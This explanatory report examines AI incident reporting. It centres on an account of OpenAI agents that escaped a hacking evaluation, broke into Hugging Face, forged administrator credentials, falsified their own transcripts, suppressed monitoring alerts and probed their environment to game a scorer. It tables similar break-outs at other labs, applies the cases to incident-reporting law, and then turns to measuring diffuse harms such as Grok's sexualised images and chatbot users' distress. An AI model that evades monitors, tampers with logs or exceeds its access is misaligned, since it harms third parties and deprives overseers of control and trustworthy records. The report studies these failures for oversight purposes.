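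| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out; by 16 July it had told the police and the public, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 19 July | Took administrator's control of some of OpenAI's own research computers | A security alarm led staff to investigate; they linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and OpenAI told the public on 21 July |

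The alarm on 19 July was about OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected it to the attack on Hugging Face after they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI therefore identified its agents partly because Hugging Face had already noticed them.

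Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' motives. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another independent research group. The three found that about 1,200 agents had joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Many agents had impossible tasks. They could already produce the answer they were supposed to obtain by hacking, but they assumed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

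The scorer made no such check, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores. People who expect misaligned systems to bungle their early plans can cite this as an example. It is weaker evidence about systems with long-term goals, because these agents were only trying to pass a test and had little reason to wait.

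The agents did limited damage. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

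Nobody was injured, so the severity was low, but the potential severity was much higher. Within 13 hours of first running code on one server, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. An intruder with that much access might have been able to tamper with models that thousands of other companies download.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it might be the last one people get. The break-in was a limited and recoverable failure that pointed to a larger danger, but it is still unclear whether it came early enough for people to act on it.

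### Other break-outs

Agents from other developers had also gained unauthorised access. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases in which their systems entered other organisations' computers. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the cases involving Google and the Australian Medicare portal, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two less dramatic ones at Anthropic.

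| Case | When it happened | When it came out | Harm | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | 30 July | Unauthorised access; a malicious software package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic |
| Meta's AI entered outside organisations' systems | Before September | By early September | Unauthorised access | Meta |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test | 2026 | Nearly two months later | Unauthorised access | Google, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it |
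| OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki | May | Early September | They filled the site with their own messages | Reuters |
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June, by California's account | By late September | Access to non-public data | OpenAI, which waited a month before emailing the government |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on a real government site instead of a practice copy | May and August | October | None; officials processed none of them | Anthropic |
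| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | October | The police received false information | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in a government simulation | Before its release in September | 28 September | None, because the targets were simulated | The UK AI Security Institute |

The details of Anthropic's three break-ins come from a July 2026 report by Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The Next Web described the British results in September 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. With OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, Astra made an unrequested attack in 29.2% of the institute's test runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

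Some of these delays arose because the company hadn't yet discovered the incident. Anthropic didn't discover the false police tip until late September, about two months after its model had sent it, and it told the police in early October. A 15-day deadline that started on discovery would have made little difference. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the breach but held off reporting it while it finished its internal investigation. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

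### California's four limbs

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a California Assembly hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The table below applies the four parts of the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

| Part of the definition | The Hugging Face break-in | Met? |
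|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack that nobody directed, but no casualties and no sign of damage approaching $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | The agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but no death or injury | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | The agents forged credentials and falsified some records of their actions | Arguable |

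The break-in came close to meeting the second part in every respect except size. SB 53 lists the kinds of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, and the agents engaged in two of them. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control.

Under the third part, a developer might also dispute whether it had lost control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to that phrase in a post that Common Dreams quoted. She thought it confused autonomy with a badly designed reward for a task people had given the AI. Her objection wouldn't change the result here, since nobody was hurt. But if an agent had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, a company could use the same argument to claim it had nothing to report.

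The fourth part is harder to dismiss. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where the recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. The falsifications were small, but at least 20% of the agents in the data had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. OpenAI relies on such records to find out what its agents have done. The agents had also forged the credentials OpenAI's systems use to decide who has administrator control.

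OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent's stated reason for changing its transcript was to deceive a person. A scorer marks a test, so it may not count as part of the developer's "controls or monitoring", though the forged credentials clearly got past a control. The lawyers could also argue that the agents' skill at hacking showed a greater risk of catastrophe, and that their deception added little to that risk.

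KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave another reason why there was no report, which was that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That interpretation of the exception is too broad, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than to elicit deception, and the agents' misconduct in May occurred during training.

Snow spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings about the transcripts, so his office may not have known about those findings. In September, a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't settle whether this incident met the fourth part.

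A later discovery may fit that part better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations wouldn't apply. The state would still have to show that the agents had used deception and that the risk of catastrophe was materially greater. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no break-out had yet clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

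Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report about any of this, because developers' reports are confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would probably have covered the break-in, but legislators then narrowed it. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* said the change weakened the duty to report hacking. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the earlier bill SB 1047, believes that it would also have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so officials never applied it.

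### New York and the European Union

New York's law would have given nearly the same result if it had been in force, because it uses the same four categories. The first three would not have applied, because there was no injury. Under the fourth, OpenAI would have had to report as soon as it had reason to believe that its agents had deceived it in the relevant way, even before it was sure. The break-in would probably have counted under the broader version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, because it involved a critical failure of OpenAI's controls.

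In the European Union, the break-in doesn't fit easily into any of the four outcomes that make an event a serious incident:

- **Death or serious harm to health:** nobody was hurt.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure:** Hugging Face might not count as critical infrastructure, and it was able to rebuild the affected servers.
- **A breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights:** a large leak of personal data might qualify, but the agents reached only five customer datasets, which seemed to contain test material.
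- **Serious harm to property or the environment:** Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, which may not be serious enough.

Whether the AI Act applies may also depend on which model is considered. The experimental model was never meant to go on the market, so the Act's research exemption might cover it. GPT-5.6 was already a commercial product, but OpenAI was testing it without its normal safeguards.

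OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office anyway. The best explanation may be the European Commission's guidance, which counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding and think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report. The AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

OpenAI filed a separate report about the German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests why a company might report an event below the threshold. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company that stays silent also risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if the Commission later disagrees with its reading of the law.

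The filing looks defensive, but it gave European officials a reason to start asking questions. California's threshold was clearer, so the company had a reason not to file there.

The length of each deadline would also have mattered if the earlier events had qualified. The next table generously assumes that each event qualified and that OpenAI understood this on the day its staff noticed the event.

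| Day the clock starts | California, 15 days | EU Code for a security breach, 5 days | New York, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents reach the internet | 10 June | 31 May | 29 May |
| 27 June: a security tool raises an alarm | 12 July | 2 July | 30 June |
| 5 July: staff find that agents have taken administrator's control | 20 July | 10 July | 8 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 25 July | 23 July |

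The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. A report prompted by the June alarm could have met California's deadline and still arrived a day after that date. New York's deadline would have fallen 11 days before it.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time he sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these allegations.

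In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that this larger figure counts cases OpenAI had reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. It might even include cases where an agent opened a forbidden website and did nothing there.

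If both figures are correct and count the same kind of event, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents, and more than 50 were still not public. If OpenAI told investigators about every minor lapse but published only the serious ones, the gap would be much less worrying.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. He wants a court order requiring the company to change its practices, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation per incident, the penalties for 80 incidents and the two named defendants would total only $400,000, so the order would probably matter more to OpenAI.

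He also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run allegedly continued for another two hours before a person stepped in. If this is accurate, the company noticed the break-out much faster than it had in July but took too long to stop it.

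OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He added that the company would continue to work with the attorney general. In the statement the Associated Press quoted, he did not dispute the number of incidents.

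### Did the high threshold do any damage?

California arguably lost little by setting a high threshold. Hugging Face told the public about the break-in three days after it ended, and OpenAI admitted its part the day after it linked the break-in to its agents. Had SB 53 applied, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report, and its report would have gone to a state office in confidence. Instead, the public got a 37-page report from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis from the outside investigators, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Other companies then disclosed cases of their own.

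Any list of known incidents omits those that nobody disclosed. KQED observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that other companies' silence didn't prove they had none. Cases at Meta and Google later came out. The figure in the lawsuit, which came from an investigation by the attorney general, gives a rough idea of how many incidents at one company may be missing from the public record.

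How the known cases became public is also less reassuring than their number. Of the nine cases here, counting Hugging Face, four became public because of a victim, journalists or government testers. The developers revealed the other five themselves, sometimes months later. A victim can report an intruder only if it notices one. Hugging Face has a security team with its own AI tools, but the owner of a dormant wiki might not look at the site for months.

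The outside investigation also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training and the company's own response. The public therefore learned a great deal about what the agents did in July, but much less about what OpenAI's staff had known in May and June.

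Those earlier months matter most for prevention. The agents that built the July message board ran on a model OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. This shared cause makes the events of May a precursor of the break-in, even though OpenAI has found no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face in May was part of the same attack. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

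A rule about near misses could have covered these signs. When agents used strangers' credentials on Hugging Face in May, they arguably met one of the unconditional triggers discussed earlier, that of leaving a test environment and entering another organisation's computers. The last of these uses came 46 days before agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, which would have been enough lead time. The June alarm came 14 days before, and the discovery on 5 July came six days before.

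It is less certain that a report would have changed anything. OpenAI's on-call staff knew more than a regulator would have, and they let the test continue. A short report saying that agents had left notes for one another might have looked harmless to an official in Sacramento. The official would have needed to understand its importance, then persuade OpenAI to stop the tests or remove the behaviour from the model.

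A reporting duty might have helped inside the company, though. One team saw the message board and the internet access in May, but the leaders who dealt with the July incident didn't know how much these discoveries mattered. If the team had been required to tell a compliance officer whenever an agent got onto the internet without permission, the same person might have received the warnings from May, June and July and seen the pattern. This is a guess about how OpenAI works, but it doesn't assume the regulator would spot danger better than the company's own engineers.

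The evidence that disclosure depended on luck and goodwill is stronger than the evidence that the high threshold did no damage. None of it yet shows that a lower threshold would have prevented the break-in.

### Evidence that could settle it

The most useful evidence would be the full list of incidents that OpenAI described to the attorney general, with when each one happened and when the company noticed it. The lawsuit may make some of this public.

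| Evidence | The threshold did little damage if... | The threshold hid useful warnings if... |
|---|---|---|
| The undisclosed incidents | Most were trivial or came after the break-in | Several came before it and involved the same failures |
| OpenAI's internal records from May to July | Staff could not have recognised the danger in time | Someone recognised it, but the warning didn't reach anyone able to stop the tests |
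| The origin of the agents' behaviour | It appeared suddenly in July | It grew during training, when engineers could still have changed the model |
| The EU's handling of OpenAI's reports | Officials learned nothing that the company wouldn't have published anyway | Officials obtained new facts or made the company fix something |

To answer the questions about OpenAI's records and the agents' training, investigators would need much more access than the company gave in August. METR has called for independent investigations into the root cause of such incidents. These would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks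 or months.

OpenAI has published some evidence on the third point. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the experimental model and found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the limits of their computing environment had both become more common as training went on. This suggests that the behaviour built up gradually and that there was something to report before July. But OpenAI found the pattern with monitoring tools it had improved after the break-in, when it knew what to look for. An investigator would have to run the tools OpenAI had in June on the same records to find out how much of the pattern its staff could have seen at the time.

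## Whether small harms can be counted and added up

The break-in at Hugging Face had dates, logs and a victim that noticed the intruders. If a chatbot makes a few of its users slightly more deluded every week, the harm may have no clear date, and no single conversation may look serious. To find out whether the problem is growing, someone must decide what counts as a case, find the cases, and know the total number of conversations they were drawn from.

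### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether written criteria would catch such harms. They drew up eight criteria for when governments should respond jointly to an AI incident, then worked through ten incidents on paper, much as security teams rehearse for a cyberattack.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
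| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude it, as it often excludes military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread | Must countries work together to contain it? |
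| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did it reveal a failure that also threatens other systems or countries? |

An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to "escalate", which means countries should coordinate a response. So does one that reaches level 4 and spreads across borders. A less severe incident that reveals a wider weakness leads to an "alert".

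| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed hackers' use of Claude for espionage; sexualised images made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; AI-written propaganda funded by Russian military intelligence; propaganda websites planted in chatbots' training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
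| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; the Israeli army's reported use of AI to identify targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear chain of causes, such as the espionage. They were harder to apply to the harms from Grok and from chatbots, because no single image or conversation was severe enough to escalate. Gomez and colleagues therefore grouped the cases under the fourth criterion and judged the severity of each group.

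That judgement is less secure than the table suggests. They write that both groups were escalated on their combined severity, but that neither reached level 4 in any one category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Each group scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding those scores together, so someone who applied it strictly might have escalated neither.

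Ten incidents can't represent every kind of AI harm. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria and chose the incidents themselves, and they accept that other assessors might have judged the incidents differently. Nobody had an independent list of incidents that ought to be escalated, so the exercise can show how a rule misses a harm but not how often.

They also compared their criteria with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and describe four design patterns that lead authorities to miss incidents:

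- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** The developer may see a model help with a weapon and never learn what the user did next, which is also an argument for reporting near misses.
- **Judging each incident alone.** A million minor cases then count as a million events that nobody needs to report.
- **Using terms that engineers can't test.** "Serious harm to a person's health" has no agreed measure in a developer's data. California's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion are easy to test, but they miss a breach that distresses 10,000 people.
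- **Expecting an event.** The rules assume that harm has a beginning and an end.

Gomez and colleagues call a continuing low-level harm across a large population a *standing condition*. Chatbots, for example, probably harm people in several countries every day, so a rule that applies whenever harm crosses a border would always apply. An authority could declare a permanent emergency, which people would soon ignore, or leave the harm out altogether.

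### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them. Most of the images would individually rate as small harms on a severity scale, though "small" is an uncomfortable word for this harm and doesn't fit the sexualised images of children, any one of which may be a serious crime.

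Gomez and colleagues give a figure of about 6,700 images an hour "at peak". This matches a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, reported in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Oh counted for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, so her figure is an hourly average over one day. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives two larger estimates, one by the *New York Times* and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, uses a slightly earlier sample.

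| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
| *New York Times* | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million, or 41% of Grok's images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Just over 3 million, or 65% |
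| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% of a sample of 20,000 |

The newspaper's estimate works out at more than 8,000 images an hour over nine days, so 6,700 an hour was probably not the peak. The totals differ largely because they are based on different definitions. The *Times* used AI models to sort 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and counted only images of women. The Center's researchers took a random sample of 20,000 images and included swimwear.

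They found 101 sexualised images of children in that sample and inferred that Grok had made more than 23,000. Even if they classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true number could be between about 18,000 and 28,000. That estimate is precise enough for an official to decide that something had gone wrong.

It also wouldn't have taken long to notice. Conger and colleagues report that Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk drew attention to the feature and 4.4 million in the next nine, 14 times as many. X began restricting the feature on 8 January. By mid-January, fewer than 10% of the images in a new sample showed people in minimal attire, down from about half, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). But users could still make more explicit images on Grok's own app and website, where outsiders can't count them.

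### Signs of distress in private chats

Chatbot conversations are private, so the public knows about them mainly from the companies. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues put this at around 500,000 people, but they include suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, which looks like a mistake. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) quotes a separate OpenAI figure of 0.15% for users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For the same number of users, that would be more than a million people a week.

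These figures count people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Some would have been ill without it, and some may have got useful help from it.

Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for what they call *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's view of reality or leads the user to act against their own values. According to Gomez and colleagues, Sharma's team found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This is worrying, but "potential" means that nobody checked whether the users later came to harm.

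The two companies' figures can't be added together because OpenAI counted users in a week, Anthropic counted conversations, and their categories only partly overlap. A man who becomes convinced his neighbours are spying on him might appear in both studies, one, or neither.

### Grouping cases with a shared cause

An authority can make some small harms visible by treating all cases with the same cause as one incident. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause before deciding whether they have a major incident to report. Gomez and colleagues list thresholds that include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and losses of €100,000.

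The water company's billing error would stand out under a similar rule, because a single software fault caused all the two-dollar overcharges.

In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a way to group repeat events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. An event is a *variant* of a known incident if it involves the same AI system, has the same causes and produces similar harms. Editors can then file thousands of variants under the original incident without investigating each one from scratch.

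The result depends on how broadly someone defines the cause. Grok's users acted independently, but they all used the same feature, so their images clearly belong together. Cases of psychological harm from chatbots are harder to group. If the cause is that lonely people confide in chatbots, cases from every company belong in one group, but if the cause is an update that made one model flatter its users, the group includes only that model's cases. The broader group is more likely to cross a threshold, but engineers can learn less from it about what to fix.

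The total also depends on the period over which harms are counted. A fault that harms 9,000 people a month would never reach 100,000 in a single month, but it would within a year.

### Raising an alarm when the rate changes

Grouping is less useful for a standing condition, because the total keeps growing as long as people use the product. For these harms, Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, which means measuring the usual rate of harm and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally. Banks do this with fraud. They expect some losses every month and investigate when losses go above a set level.

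Suppose a company's reviewers normally find signs of mania in 700 of every million conversations. If the cases are independent of one another, the count will vary by chance with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of about the square root of 700, or 26. An alarm set three standard deviations above the baseline would sound at

700 + 3 × 26 ≈ 780

Chance alone would set off the alarm about once in 700 checks. A company that checked one category each day could expect a false alarm roughly every two years, or about one a week if it checked 100 categories each day.

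Sample size makes a large difference.

| Conversations checked | Expected cases | Alarm at about | Smallest rise that sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 15 | More than double |
| 1 million | 700 | 780 | 11% |
| 100 million | 70,000 | 70,800 | About 1% |

A small company could therefore double its users' risk without setting off the alarm, while a very large one would set it off with changes too small to matter. The large company needs a tolerance based on how much extra harm is acceptable, which can't be calculated.

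Real cases are also unlikely to be independent. If each affected user has four conversations that show signs of mania, the 700 cases come from 175 people. The standard deviation is then 4 × √175, or about 53, and the alarm should sound at about 860 cases. A news story about chatbots and mental illness could also lead many people to raise the subject on the same day.

A gradual rise is harder to catch than a sudden one. Suppose the rate grows by 1% a month. If the company keeps its original baseline of 700, the expected count passes 780 in the eleventh month. If it instead updates the baseline every month, each month looks normal, and the rate reaches nearly 1,300 cases per million after five years without setting off an alarm. The trend Sharma and his co-authors found in Claude conversations took about a year to appear, so a monitor for that harm would need a fixed baseline.

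Under a fixed baseline, the first 700 cases still count as normal. A regulator might reasonably want the company to reduce them, and would have to set a separate target to do so.

Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on shared definitions of harm first, then having companies measure continuously, and only then setting tolerances. The order matters because a company that picks its own definition also picks its own baseline. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado say that acceptable baselines for deepfakes and psychological harm, and the change that should raise an alarm, still need to be defined.

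### Testing reports as they arrive

A stable overall rate can hide harm to one group of people. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a statistical test to find such a group. People who think a system has harmed them send in reports, and after each report an analyst checks whether any group accounts for far more of the reports than its size would suggest. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) explains that reports are combined this way because one person often can't tell bad luck from a pattern.

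For each group, the analyst needs its share of everyone who uses the system (μ₀), its share of the reports (μ), and a multiple chosen in advance (β). The two hypotheses are

H₀: μ < β × μ₀ (the group is not overrepresented by that much)

H₁: μ > β × μ₀ (it is)

If one district has 10% of the water company's customers and β is 2, the analyst asks whether the district sends more than 20% of the complaints about itchy skin. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable, because an analyst who repeats it after every complaint will eventually get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues offer two kinds of test that allow for constant checking.

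One of them works like a series of bets against H₀. The analyst starts with an imaginary dollar. With the largest bet the rules allow, a complaint from the district multiplies the money by 1.8 and a complaint from anywhere else multiplies it by 0.8. If the district sends exactly 20% of the complaints, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

so the analyst can't expect to make money, and large winnings are evidence against H₀. The stopping rule says how large. If the city has 29 districts and the analyst accepts a 10% chance of ever accusing any of them wrongly, the alarm sounds when the dollar has grown to 29 / 0.1, or $290. If half the complaints come from the district, that takes about 31 complaints. In the actual test, the size of the bet changes as the evidence comes in.

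Dai and colleagues tried their tests on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β at 2, the tests picked out men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, which would have been between 22 February and 28 March 2021. This is impressive, but they already knew which side effect to look for. An analyst in early 2021 might have learned that from doctors' case studies.

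They also simulated complaints from rejected mortgage applicants, using 2019 data from three large American lenders and 115 groups. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed between about 400 and 640 complaints on average, depending on who was likely to complain. The groups it flagged first had been refused despite healthy finances at a rate at least 65% higher on average. With β at 1.8, the test needed thousands of complaints.

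People differ in how readily they complain, which makes this method less reliable. If a group sends at most 25% more reports per case of harm than the average, and it is overrepresented among the reports by a factor of 1.75, its true risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. But analysts rarely know the upper limit on how much more a group reports. In one simulation, the applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to complain, and the quickest version of the test flagged groups whose true risk was only 5% above average.

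The test also compares groups only with one another. If the agent doubled the dose of caustic soda everywhere, complaints might double in every district. Each district's share would then stay the same, and the test would miss the change. To detect it, an analyst would also need a baseline complaint rate.

### What public databases leave out

Researchers without access to company data mostly rely on two public databases. When Mengesha and colleagues examined them, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218. The numbers differ partly because volunteers submit most of the AI Incident Database's reports and editors review them, while software compiles the OECD's from news stories.

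A harm reaches either database only if someone detects it, recognises AI's part in it, records it and tells others, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it. If half the cases passed each of these six stages, the database would contain one in 64. Mengesha and colleagues think dramatic harms to English speakers are the most likely to get through. A credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear.

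A few people's reading habits also affect which incidents are recorded. At the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions (84%).

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection. Both sources define an incident as a single event, so the researchers expected them to miss harms that build up, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. They also suspected that sensational subjects like deepfakes are overrepresented.

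Incident entries are not a consistent unit for counting harm. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) records about three million images as one entry. But the OECD's software groups news stories in four-day periods, so a death in January and a lawsuit about it in June may become two entries. Counting entries would then give the lawsuit as much weight as the three million images.

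### More harm or more users

A rising count of incidents may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested. To tell these apart, an analyst needs to know the *exposure*, the number of opportunities for harm.

Mengesha and colleagues tried this with American users who talked to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted the conversations in which the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it.

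| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | About 4 million | About 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
| Share with such a reply | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad replies rose by about two-thirds while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. A regulator who looked only at the total would think the chatbots had become worse, but might overlook an extra 1.6 million bad replies by looking only at the rate.

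These figures are fragile because Mengesha and colleagues assumed that every company's users and chatbots behaved like OpenAI's. They also applied OpenAI's 0.15% to both years, so the fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's own tests of its newer models. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 59% probability that exposure had grown while the risk per conversation hadn't, and 10% that the risk per conversation had risen. In most of the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

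No classification could be reached for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because criminals don't publish how many people they try to cheat, and many people who see through a scam never report it.

### Who can see the cases, and who can explain them

Developers can count conversations with distressed users, but they seldom learn what happened to those users afterwards. Hospital staff see the patient but not the conversation. Even with both records, a psychiatrist may be unable to say whether a particular patient would have become ill without the chatbot.

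Comparing large numbers of conversations can reveal harms that an individual incident report could not. Suppose a company gives a new model to a random half of its users, and signs of mania appear in 800 of every million conversations with the new model and 700 of every million with the old one. The new model is probably responsible for the difference, although nobody can tell which conversations it affected. But only the company can run this experiment, and it has little reason to publish a bad result.

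An authority that wanted the industry's total would need data from several companies in the same format. Even this data would miss some campaigns. Gomez and Machado point out that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some state-run propaganda networks that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

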